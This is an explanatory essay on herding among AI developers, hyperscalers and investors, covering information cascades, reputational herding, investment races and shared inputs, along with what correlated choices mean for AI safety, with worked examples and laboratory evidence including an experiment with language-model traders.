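# Herding among AI developers and investors and its effect on safety

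## Why AI companies and investors may act alike, and why it matters for safety

On 29 April 2026 Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft each told investors that they would spend billions of dollars more on artificial intelligence, and they gave overlapping reasons (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending*). Alphabet's finance chief cited unprecedented demand for computing power, and Microsoft's chief executive attributed about $25 billion of its planned spending to higher component prices. Similarly, in February Alphabet announced a record spending plan one week after Meta announced that it would nearly double its own (Fortune, 2026). In late October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day and Amazon's about 7% after disappointing results, which Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, described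 as mixed. Both companies kept their spending plans for the year and told investors to expect more spending in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

Economists use "herding" to mean copying others' choices because others made them, while giving one's own information less weight. Companies that make the same large bet within weeks of each other may look like a herd without meeting this definition. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) define herding by comparing what an investor does with what she would have done without knowing others' decisions. She herds if she would have invested but decides not to because others stayed out, or if she would have stayed out but invests because others did.

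In their example, 100 investors are considering an emerging market. Each has a private signal, meaning evidence the others do not see. Twenty think the investment is worthwhile and eighty do not, so if they pooled their views they would stay away. But they decide one after another, without sharing their reasoning. If the first few to decide are among the twenty, some of the eighty may conclude that the early investors know something they don't, and most of the group may end up investing.

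Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, use "herding" more broadly, for any similarity in behavior that comes from people interacting, including cases where one person's choice changes what another stands to gain. The narrow sense is more useful for AI, because a company can match a rival's spending without doubting its own evidence.

Much of the copying, if there is any, would happen among three groups. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies, often in funding rounds that one firm leads and others join. All three can watch their peers closely, which copying requires. Bikhchandani and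 Sharma doubt that stock traders see one another's holdings soon enough to copy trades in individual stocks, but hyperscalers announce their plans publicly every quarter, so their rivals can follow them.

### Five explanations for the same choice

The simplest explanation is common information. Independent people who see the same evidence can make the same choice without herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". For example, when interest rates suddenly rise, many investors sell shares without watching one another, and the outcome is efficient. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) made the same criticism of earlier research on financial markets, which treated clusters of similar trades as herding when a public announcement could have caused them.

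AI companies and investors can respond to plenty of public evidence, including published research, test scores and the prices customers pay. If this shared information explains why they act alike, their choices should look well founded in hindsight, with data centres filling up and favoured research methods working. This test applies to many decisions taken together, not to a single one. Hirshleifer and Teoh warn that even an efficient market lacks perfect foresight, so a bad outcome does not prove that investors were following each other irrationally. Copying can also lead to good outcomes, since followers sometimes copy someone who is right.

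An information cascade is a run of identical choices in which each person rationally ignores their private information because earlier choices outweigh it. For example, a company that sees several able rivals buy chips has some reason to think they know something, and that reason may be stronger than its own doubts. This harms companies that decide later, because they cannot learn anything about a buyer's evidence from its purchase if it would have bought the chips whatever that evidence showed. Many purchases may therefore be based on what only the first few buyers knew.

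A cascade should be fragile because so little information supports it, whereas conformity that rests on punishing deviants is much sturdier. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as fragile if one more public signal, no more accurate than the signal a single individual already holds, would with some positive probability make the next person's action depend on their own signal again. Modest public news should therefore be enough to change what some followers do, for instance if one company admits that its new data centre is half empty.

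The October results are a poor test of whether AI spending is fragile. The bad news was largely about other businesses and cash flow, while cloud revenue grew quickly. Alphabet and Amazon also set out their spending plans in the same round of results that sent their shares down, so their later plans would be better evidence.

People may also copy others to avoid looking less able than them, since a mistake harms a reputation less when others make it too. This is called reputational herding. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who mimic other managers' investments and ignore substantive private information, which is rational for the managers but inefficient for society. Unlike someone in a cascade, who thinks the crowd is probably right, a manager protecting a reputation may suspect that the crowd is wrong and join it anyway.

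Copying of this sort should increase with career risk. A hired chief executive whom the board can dismiss should copy rivals more than a founder who controls the votes, and a fund manager whose pay depends on beating a benchmark should copy other investors more than someone investing their own money. Fragility is less useful for telling this kind of copying from other kinds, because Bikhchandani and Sharma expect reputational herds to be fragile too. In July 2026 Semafor reported that Tesla's investors were worried that the company was not spending enough on AI. Such pressure could push a manager to conform, but it doesn't prove herding, because the investors may have been right about what Tesla's ambitions require.

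In an investment contest, firms race for a few dominant positions and each firm's best level of spending depends on what its rivals spend, so firms can act alike without copying one another. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models the AI boom this way. When a firm spends more, part of its gain is market share it takes from rivals. Society as a whole doesn't gain from that transfer, so firms commit more capital than the technology's overall returns justify.

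A small example shows why. Suppose four firms compete for a market worth 100, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of their total spending. If every firm spends $y$, then a firm that considers spending $x$ instead can expect a profit of

$$\frac{100x}{x+3y}-x.$$

No firm wants to change its spending when $x=y=18.75$. Each then takes a quarter of the market, worth 25, and keeps 6.25 after costs. If all four spent half as much, each would still take a quarter and would keep more than 15. But a firm that cut its spending alone would lose share to the other three. Every firm in the example overspends even though it knows the size of the market and its rivals' plans. Better public information would not fix this, which should distinguish a contest from a cascade.

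Executives sometimes justify AI spending in ways that are consistent with a contest between companies. In Axios' *Tech's AI message to Wall Street* (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argues that underinvesting is a much greater risk than overinvesting. Competition may not be the reason, though, because executives also said they could find other uses for spare data centres. If that is true, building too much would be the cheaper mistake even for a company with no rivals.

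The fifth explanation is that companies share inputs such as chips, staff, funders or training data. Gambacorta and Shreeti, two BIS economists, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many products) and applications. Relying on the same supplier at any layer can lead companies to make similar choices. The component prices that Microsoft mentioned in April are a simple example. When memory chips become more expensive, every buyer spends more, even if none of them orders more chips.

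Hardware can shape research too. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) describes how graphics processors, built for video games, happened to suit deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large datasets. That match drew in money, which paid for more data and more computing of the same kind. Funding also ties companies together. In a June article on a BIS warning, Fortune (2026) reported that hyperscalers take equity stakes in AI labs as part of a network of private deals that also includes chipmakers.

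AI models are themselves becoming a shared input. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same underlying model, so their decisions are correlated. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes a warning from Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could promote herding because firms would get "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". This is not herding in the narrow sense, because the firms need not know of each other's existence. If shared inputs cause the similarity, companies that use the same chips or the same model should resemble each other even when they cannot see each other's choices, and a company that switches supplier should begin to diverge from the others.

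These tests are hard to apply in practice. Bikhchandani and Sharma think it may be impossible to separate herding from a shared response to the same facts, because records of what people bought don't show why they bought it. Data on what each person expected beforehand would help, but outsiders rarely have it. Several causes can also operate at once. A hyperscaler might build because customers are waiting, build faster because a rival is building, and find the decision easy to defend to its board because everyone else made the same one.

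Telling these causes apart is still worthwhile because they have different remedies. Publishing what individual companies know could break an information cascade, but it would not change a contest between them. Protecting people who depart from the consensus and turn out to be wrong would weaken reputational herding, but it would not relieve a shortage of alternative chips.

### What similarity can do to safety

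Similarity among companies can be dangerous whether or not they copied each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes this argument about AI agents in finance. Whether herding is rational for the individual matters for studying asset prices, but rational and irrational herding both increase expected losses in the worst cases. Likewise, if frontier developers all rely on a safety method with the same hidden flaw, the flaw is equally dangerous whether they copied the method or chose it independently.

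Not every difference between companies is worth having. For example, a developer that skips its safety tests differs from its rivals without making anyone safer. The important kind is safety-relevant diversity, meaning differences in technical approach, safety method, timing of risky bets or forecast that change the chance or size of an AI failure.

Technical approaches are the broadest of the four kinds. Klinger and colleagues value variety here partly because a field with only one design has nothing to switch to when it discovers a serious defect, and partly because new designs often come from combining old ones. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the concentration on today's language models is understandable, as shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but objects that it narrows the search for alternatives. However, a different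 design is not necessarily safer, and a field that splits its effort among many designs may understand each of them less well.

Differences in safety methods matter because developers seldom rely on just one. Defence in depth means using several methods together so that one can hold when another fails. How much this helps depends on how far the methods share failure modes, the conditions under which a method has a real chance of not working. Suppose each of two tests misses one dangerous model in ten. If the misses are independent, about one dangerous model in a hundred will get past both. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that if failure modes are highly correlated, the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it may seem.

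Developers choose when to take risky steps, such as releasing a far more capable model or giving it more freedom to act. When one developer moves first, the others can learn from what goes wrong, but if they all move in the same month, a shared flaw can reach all their users before anyone has had a warning. A race pushes developers to move closer together in time, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier work on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful. Staggering these steps helps only if the first failure is small enough for others to survive and learn from.

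The remaining kind involves forecasts. Developers, investors and governments prepare for the future they expect, so if they all share the same wrong forecast of AI progress, they will all be unprepared. Varied forecasts make it more likely that someone has planned for what happens. Copying also makes a forecast look better supported than it is, because ten experts who agree look like ten pieces of evidence even when nine of them copied the tenth.

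Counting AI companies is a poor way to measure how differently they act. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families may overstate the diversity of a group of AI systems, and recommends checking how the models behave and whether they fail together. Similarly, ten safety methods or ten start-ups may be less varied than their number suggests.

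### Three questions about herding

Herding could narrow research if researchers crowd into one technical approach, and venture investors fund it, because others already have. But they would also do this if the approach were the best one available. Herding is a more likely explanation when people have evidence for an alternative and set it aside after seeing what everyone else has chosen.

Herding could lead developers and hyperscalers to take on the same risks at the same time, through similar spending, shared safety methods, or safety policies that loosen when a rival's do. Competition or dependence on the same suppliers could also produce all of this without any herding.

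Herding may also silence dissent. Hirshleifer and Teoh observe that people who rely heavily on their own information help those who come after them, because others can learn from their actions. Forecasters, employees and outside evaluators can help others in AI this way. But if an engineer sees a model fail in a worrying way and keeps quiet because her colleagues seem calm, they miss evidence that might have changed their minds.

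## Information cascades and the experiments that tested them

A group can lose useful evidence even when nobody is afraid to disagree. In 1992, economists published two models of how this happens. One of them, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the idea with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Each of 100 people also has a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A.

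The second person can work out what the first person's signal was. That signal cancels her own, so she relies on the initial 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

If the second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known that it favoured B and would have gone to B, as would everyone after that. Her choice was sensible given what she knew, but it harmed the people behind her. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

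In Banerjee's full model, people choose among options along a line, only one of which pays anything. Some people receive a signal pointing to one option, and the signal may be false. If the first two people choose the same option because of a signal, the third should ignore her own signal and join them. The chance that nobody ever picks the right option therefore stays above zero however many people take part. If they all chose without seeing each other's choices, a large enough group would include someone who found it. Banerjee shows that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

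This version resembles the search for a research method more than the restaurant example does, because there are many possible methods and nobody learns whether one works until someone tries it. Banerjee mentions academics who choose a topic because it is "hot".

### A worked example

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) use a simpler choice between adopting something and rejecting it. Suppose companies decide one after another whether to adopt a new training method, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each company runs a private test that is right 70% of the time. It can see earlier companies' choices but not their test results. When its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own test.

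The first company does what its test recommends. The second can infer that test result from the first company's choice. If its own result agrees, it makes the same choice, and if not, its evidence is balanced and it follows its own test. Each of the first two choices therefore reveals a test result. If both companies adopt the method, the probability that it is good is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 84.5\%.$$

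Suppose the third company's test comes out badly. The company then knows of two good results and one bad one. The bad result cancels one of the good ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the method is good, so the company adopts it anyway. It would have adopted the method whatever its test had shown, so the fourth company learns nothing from its decision and is in the same position, as is every company after that.

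If the first two companies disagree, their results cancel out and the third company starts afresh. Any pair of companies has a 49% chance of both being right, a 9% chance of both being wrong and a 42% chance of splitting. Since a split only restarts the process, the probability that the eventual cascade is wrong is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.49+0.09}\approx 15.5\%.$$

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has begun is 42% after two companies, 18% after four and about 1% after ten.

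Companies in the cascade are wrong about 15.5% of the time, compared with 30% for a company that relied only on its own test. But the cascade leaves most of their test results unused. If 21 companies pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 3% of the time, and the error rate would keep shrinking as more companies joined. In a cascade, the error rate stays about the same whether there are 21 companies or 21,000.

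These figures depend on how companies break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, a company with balanced evidence tosses a coin, so the second company sometimes copies the first despite its own test result. Two matching choices therefore carry less information. With tests that are 70% accurate, the cascade is wrong 24.7% of the time.

The order in which companies decide also matters. Suppose the first company's test is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70% accurate. The second company should defer to the first, and so should all the others, which leaves them wrong 29% of the time. If the first company's test were slightly worse than the rest, the second company would use its own result, and everyone from the third onwards would be better off. But Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed usually go first, because they gain least by waiting to see what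 others do.

### Why one public result can break a cascade

Even if a thousand companies have adopted the method, their choices reflect only two test results. If an independent laboratory publishes a bad result from its own test, also 70% accurate, this cancels one of the two good results and lowers the probability that the method is good from 84.5% to 70%. The next company whose private test is bad has balanced evidence, so it rejects the method. Companies are acting on their own tests again, so later companies can learn from their choices.

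A more accurate public test could reverse the cascade. If the laboratory's test were 95% accurate, a bad result would lower the probability to about 22%. Even a company with a good private result would then estimate it at only 40%, so every company would reject the method. If the thousand companies had published their own test results all along, one more 70% accurate result would barely have changed the probability.

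Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much occasional public signals help when private signals are 75% accurate and the public ones are no more accurate than that. Without any public signals, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. The chance rises to 86% if, on average, one public signal arrives over the whole sequence, and to 98% if ten do.

However, a weak public signal that arrives before anyone has chosen can make the first choices less informative, and some people may end up worse off than if they had never heard it. Once a cascade has begun, later choices carry no information, so further public news cannot make them less informative, and everyone benefits from hearing it.

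One of the paper's farming examples shows what such a reversal might look like outside a model. In a New Mexico village of 84 growers, the share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, after the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. This is only a possible cascade, since the growers may have learned about both the yield and the taste from their own fields.

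### What prices change

In both 1992 models, a choice costs the same however popular it becomes. Share prices, however, change with demand, and Avery and Zemsky showed in 1998 how much difference a flexible price can make. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Hansen and Lee (2025), sets out a version of Avery and Zemsky's argument.

Suppose a share will be worth either 100 or nothing, and a dealer, called a market maker, sets the price at the value that past trades imply. After two purchases by traders with 70% accurate signals, the price is 84.5. The next trader has a bad signal and values the share at 70. She would buy if the price were still 50, just as the third company adopted the method, but at 84.5 she sells. A trader with a good signal would value the share at about 93 and buy. Because traders act on their own signals, every trade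 adds information and no cascade starts.

Herding can return if the price lags behind what traders know. Suppose traders have learned that an event has changed the share's value, while the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of this. The market maker will attribute most trades to uninformed people and adjust the price cautiously. Under Hansen and Lee's rule, two purchases raise the price from 50 to only about 58. An informed trader with a bad signal still values the share at about 69, so she buys. The herd is temporary because the price keeps moving and eventually makes private signals worth using again.

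A company choosing a research direction faces no price of this kind. As more companies adopt a method, the cost of adopting it does not rise in step with the evidence in its favour, and doubters cannot short it. Specialists in a popular method may become harder to hire, though, and a crowded field may leave each company with less to gain. Both discourage crowding, but how strongly depends on how scarce the specialists are and how many rivals there are, so the effect is not necessarily strongest where the evidence is most misleading. Investors in AI companies do face prices, so the simple cascade model fits them less well.

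### Testing cascades with urns

In a laboratory, unlike in real markets, researchers can give participants their private signals. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, did this with two urns. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from the urn in use, then publicly guessed which urn it was, knowing the earlier guesses. Participants earned money for correct guesses.

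In the symmetric version of Anderson and Holt's experiment, one urn held two balls of one type and one of another, and the other urn held the reverse, so a drawn ball matched the right urn two times in three. After two people guess the same urn, that urn is 80% likely to be the right one. A third person who draws a contrary ball should still think it 67% likely and follow the others. Anderson and Holt found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow.

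Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, doubted that people followed others because they had updated probabilities correctly. They ran their own experiment and found little sign that participants updated this way. A simple rule, "follow your own signal", explained the choices much better. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the rule and the correct calculation recommend the same guess in most rounds, and only the rounds where they differ can show which one people are using.

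*Information Cascades* (Alevy, Haigh and List, 2006) collected many such cases and tested whether experienced traders behave differently from students. The participants were 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade and 54 undergraduates, who played 15 rounds in groups of five or six. A correct guess earned a professional $4 and a student $1. In 441 of the 1,647 guesses, participants should have ignored their own ball according to the theory, and they did so 56% of the time. The rate was 61% for students and 49% for professionals, though the difference was not statistically significant.

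The professionals had some reason to be wary of the crowd. In the symmetric game, if nobody made errors, a player who saw two matching guesses and drew a contrary ball could be 67% confident that the earlier guesses were right. But professionals made many errors in the opening turns. When Alevy and colleagues allowed for these, the figure fell to 51%, so a professional who followed her own ball was almost as likely to be right as one who followed the crowd. Among students, whose early guesses were more reliable, the figure was 59%.

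Professionals were also better at judging when to follow. In a harder version, the experimenters added four balls of the same type to both urns, so drawing that type revealed very little. In this version, 8 of the professionals' 66 cascade guesses were wrong, compared with 25 of the students' 99. Professionals joined cascades more readily when the people ahead of them had a record of sound guesses, whereas students did not. Professionals also improved with practice. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which they joined wrong cascades fell from 13% to 2%, while the rate for correct ones rose from 24% to 46%.

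In the harder version, both groups also tended to count balls without considering how informative each one was, even when one informative ball should have outweighed several uninformative ones. Participants guessed correctly 44% of the time when counting gave the wrong answer, compared with 81% in the rest of that version. Several companies adopting a method for weak reasons could similarly mislead observers who count the companies and ignore how good each one's evidence was.

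### Traders, human and artificial

The reward in these urn games stayed the same however many people had chosen an urn, so the games could not show the effect of a moving price. Cipriani and Guarino (2008) tested this in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets: An Experiment with Financial Market Professionals*, with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. In groups of eight, they traded a share worth either 100 or nothing, using signals that were 70% accurate. Before receiving a signal, each trader had to choose what she would do if it was good and if it was bad, so the researchers could see directly when the signal made no difference to her decision.

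In one treatment, the price moved with each trade, so herding was never profitable. In the other, the price lagged, as in the example above, so herding was sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee later repeated both treatments with language models in place of the professionals, averaging the results across Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

| What the trader chose | Professionals, price keeps up | Language models, price keeps up | Professionals, price lags | Language models, price lags |
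|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follow one signal, not trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Same trade on both signals | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Trade against both signals | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the price kept up with trades, the professionals seldom herded, as the theory predicts. Some bet against the crowd whatever their signal, which the theory does not explain. When the price lagged, Cipriani and Guarino saw more herding, though less than the theory predicts, and the betting against the crowd disappeared. So although the professionals herded more, they were less likely overall to make the same trade regardless of their signal.

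The language models never herded in either treatment, although copying would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions when the price lagged. Hansen and Lee also fixed the price at 50, which is close to the original cascade model. The language models then followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although copying would have been better in 38% of decisions.

Their written explanations suggest why. In nearly two thirds of them, the model valued the share using only its own signal, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because its valuation of 30 was above the price, even though four sales in a row had just pushed the price down. An agent like this is independent because it fails to learn from others. Its choices remain informative for other traders, but the agent itself does worse as a result.

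Hansen and Lee made the models herd by telling them in the prompt when herding was optimal. With a lagging price, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, well short of the 82% in which it was optimal. The models' average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. With a fixed price, herding was optimal in 51% of all decisions. The models herded in most of these cases (44% of all decisions), but they also sometimes herded when it was not optimal.

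When the experimenters used red for good news and green for bad news, Claude 3.5 traded against its signals every time. Llama 3 sometimes bought regardless of the signal, apparently because it still treated green as encouraging, and some of these purchases followed the crowd. Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Telling the models to act like humans driven partly by greed and fear made little difference, and neither did lengthening the sessions.

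All four models are several generations old, so the lack of herding may not carry over to current ones. A more capable model might work out for itself what to infer from the earlier trades, as the theory predicts. It would then earn more and herd more, and others would learn less from its trades. Companies that adapt models for trading would probably encourage this, since they want profits.

### When many people ask the same AI

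Each language model in that experiment received its own signal, but in practice many people may consult the same AI system and get the same answer. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) adds a shared AI adviser to the 1992 model. Some people see the adviser's signal, while the rest have independent signals. Everyone can see earlier choices, but not who used the AI.

A calculation simpler than Wang's full model shows the two effects. Suppose half of all people use the adviser, and the adviser and the independent signals are both 70% accurate. The first two people then make the same choice about 69% of the time, compared with 58% if everyone had independent signals, because they may both be repeating the same advice. Wang calls this the echo-herding effect. The echo-discount effect arises because a sensible observer allows for this repetition, so two matching choices make her about 79%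 confident that they are right, compared with 84.5% if everyone had independent signals.

Which effect matters more depends on the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is less accurate than people's own signals, its users start copying the crowd before others do, so its signal never becomes public. Under the tie rule in the worked example, any use of such an adviser makes a wrong cascade more likely. If people break ties at random, wrong cascades can become less likely when a small share of people use the adviser, because observers discount what they see and rely on their own signals for longer. Once more than half of people use it, wrong cascades become more likely under either rule.

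A very accurate AI adviser can instead determine what everyone does from then on. When a user sees advice that contradicts the crowd, she follows it, and her choice reveals the advice to everyone. If independent signals are 70% accurate, this happens when the adviser is more than 84.5% accurate, because its advice then outweighs two matching signals. The group is then wrong as often as the adviser is. With a 90% accurate adviser, it would be wrong 10% of the time, however many people had independent evidence.

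Between these two cases, a better adviser can make the group worse off. With independent signals at 70% accuracy and a tenth of people using the AI, Wang finds some accuracy levels at which improving the adviser slightly raises the chance of a wrong cascade by three or four percentage points. This happens because the adviser's accuracy changes how many further choices it takes to start a cascade in either direction.

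Wang assumes that people know how many others use the AI and discount their agreement correctly. The urn experiments give mixed support for this. The Chicago professionals paid attention to the quality of earlier guesses, but both groups struggled when they had to weigh signals instead of counting them. People who do not realise that their peers are asking the same AI would not discount the agreement this produces.

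### How well the model fits AI developers

AI developers meet two of the main conditions for a cascade. They can see many of each other's choices, including product launches, published methods and spending plans, but not all the reasons for them. A company rarely publishes every internal test, failed experiment or customer forecast behind a decision. Some reasons do get out, because researchers publish papers and change employers, and followers can learn more from a reason than from a choice alone. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a company that adopts a method than one that tries it and drops it. Unless they allow for this, they will overestimate how many companies think the method works.

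Other assumptions of the cascade models fit AI developers badly. In the models, each person chooses once, in a fixed order, whereas a developer can wait and can revise its plans every few months. The models' choice is also yes or no, but a developer can put a tenth of its researchers on a method or nine tenths, and rivals can infer something about its confidence from the share. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuous range. The models also assume that the payoff from a choice doesn't depend on what others do, which is not true of companies in an investment contest.

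Most importantly, developers get results as they go. They learn how a new model performs in tests, whether customers pay for it and what it costs to run. According to the 1992 calculations, even a few such results should correct most mistaken cascades, so a cascade toward a method that clearly does not work should not last long.

However, these results are mostly about methods that someone is using. Developers learn a great deal about language models because they build so many of them. If a cascade has led them all away from an alternative that would have worked, nobody tests it, so there are no results that could change their minds. This is the case in Banerjee's model where no one picks the right option. A mistaken cascade is therefore likely to last longer when developers neglect a good method than when they adopt a bad one.

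Safety methods can be an exception, because a bad one may stay in use for a long time. A developer can see within weeks that a product is not selling, but if a safety method fails only in rare situations, or only with models more capable than today's, years of use may not expose the flaw. Developers could then all keep using it, each taking the others' confidence as evidence that it works.

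## Reputational herding and the evidence from analysts and fund managers

Managers who invest other people's money may instead copy others to protect their reputations. Employers and clients cannot see a manager's ability directly, so they judge it by the manager's decisions and results. Scharfstein and Stein showed how this could lead a manager to copy a colleague's investment even when the two managers' combined evidence is against it.

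### Why a shared mistake costs less

Suppose two managers, Ann and Ben, decide in turn whether to invest in projects that will either both succeed or both fail. Each manager is either able or not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each has a private signal about the projects, which is informative if the manager is able and noise otherwise. Ann and Ben care only about how able the market thinks they are once it has seen their decisions and the outcome.

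The model also assumes that able managers tend to receive the same signal because they study the same reality. When the evidence is misleading, they all make the same mistake, while less able managers make unrelated ones. Agreement between two managers is therefore a sign that both are able.

Ann has nobody to copy, so she follows her signal, which is good, and invests. Ben's signal is bad. If he declines, the market will see that they disagree and conclude that at least one of them probably lacks ability. If he invests, he will seem to have had the same signal as Ann.

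Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 90% of the time, and that a less able manager's is right half the time. Success and failure are equally likely at the start, and again after one good signal and one bad one. If the market expects both managers to follow their own signals, it will judge the probability that Ben is able as follows:

| What Ben does | Signals are independent | Able managers always get the same signal |
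|---|---|---|
| Declines and is right | 64% | 60% |
| Declines and is wrong | 17% | 7% |
| Declines, on average | 40% | 33% |
| Invests and is right | 64% | 66% |
| Invests and is wrong | 17% | 33% |
| Invests, on average | 40% | 50% |

With independent signals, Ben's reputation depends only on whether he is right. Both choices are equally likely to be right, so he has no reason to hide his signal. With shared signals, his reputation is 7% if he is wrong alone but 33% if he and Ann are both wrong, because the same evidence could have misled two able people. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, calls this the "sharing-the-blame" effect.

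The market can work this out too, so it will expect Ben to invest whatever his signal. It will learn nothing about him when he does, and his reputation will stay at 50%. That is still better than the 33% he can expect from declining, so he invests. If a success earns 100 and a failure loses 120, the investment loses his employer 10 on average. Someone investing her own money who had seen both signals would have declined.

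Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (2000) that this argument needs correlated signals only because success and failure start out equally likely. If the starting odds favour Ann's choice, Ben can herd even with independent signals. Suppose the projects start with a 60% chance of success. One good and one bad signal cancel out, so the chance is still 60%. Ben's expected reputation is then 45% if he invests and 36% if he declines, because he is more likely to look right by investing. He would therefore invest even if a failure cost his employer far more than a success earned.

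In some settings, herding still depends on correlation between able managers' signals. If Ann's and Ben's projects are unrelated, he learns nothing about his own project from her choice, so he has a reason to copy her only if able managers' signals are correlated. Correlation also matters when managers know something about their own ability. In the example, suppose the market thinks Ben is 50% likely to be able, but he has private evidence that leads him to a different estimate. If his estimate is below about 60%, he herds even when signals are independent. Between 60% and two thirds, he herds only if able managers share signals. Above two thirds, he is confident enough to contradict Ann.

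### Why some experts exaggerate their differences

Managers who know they are able want to show it, and one way is to act boldly. In Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model, as Valsecchi describes it, a manager invests in the same project over many periods and receives a new signal each time. An able manager's signals are more precise, so she should respond to them more strongly. For instance, she might move her estimate halfway towards a new signal when a less able manager should move only a quarter of the way. A manager therefore overreacts to news early in her career to look more able than she is. Later, a large change of plan would suggest that her earlier decisions rested on poor information, so she sticks to her plans for too long.

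This prediction applies best where results arrive slowly. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) point out in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that the market in Prendergast and Stole's model judges managers by their decisions, without seeing how the project turned out. Once the market can compare decisions with results, bold managers risk exposing how imprecise their information was.

Effinger and Polborn (2001) argued in *Herding and anti-herding* that managers may also differ because an able manager may be worth more when her rivals are not able. In the example above, with shared signals, the chance that Ben is able and Ann is not averages 33% if he declines and 17% if he invests. If the market paid only for being the sole able manager, he would reveal his disagreement. Effinger and Polborn found that when the premium for being the only able manager is large enough, the second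 manager may contradict the first even if their signals agree.

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the market rewards forecasters for being accurate or for being the most accurate. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares these two incentives. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has an equally reliable private signal that points to 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. If the market believed she was honest, it would infer from this forecast that her signal was 4%. But she expects growth to be about 3%, so she would look better informed if the market thought her signal was 3%, which it would if she forecast 2.5%.

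The market will eventually expect this shading and stop taking her numbers at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, she can credibly convey whether her signal was above or below the general expectation, but not by how much, so her wish to seem accurate makes her forecasts less useful.

In a contest, the forecaster closest to the outcome wins a prize and splits it with anyone equally close. The honest forecast of 3% gives her the best chance of winning, but other forecasts cluster near the general expectation of 2%, so she would share the prize with many people. If she moves a little further from 2%, her chance of winning barely falls and she shares with fewer people. In the model's equilibrium with a very large number of forecasters, she puts 62% of the weight on her own signal instead of the honest 50%, and forecasts about 3.2%.

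Neither distortion is inevitable. In *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017) studied an expert who has no rivals to beat and no reputation to build, because everyone already knows her ability. Her pay follows the logarithmic scoring rule, which rewards her according to how much probability she gave to what happened. They found that she does best by always telling the truth.

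### Measuring whether funds trade together

Field researchers cannot see private signals, so many of them have looked at whether investors make the same trades. The standard measure comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*. For each company's shares $i$ in each quarter $t$, it is

$$H_{it}=\left|\frac{B_{it}}{B_{it}+S_{it}}-p_t\right|-AF_{it}.$$

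Here $B_{it}$ is the number of managers who were net buyers of the shares and $S_{it}$ is the number who were net sellers. The term $p_t$ is the average proportion of buyers across all companies that quarter, so a quarter in which managers bought more of everything does not count as herding. The adjustment $AF_{it}$ is the gap expected by chance if managers traded independently.

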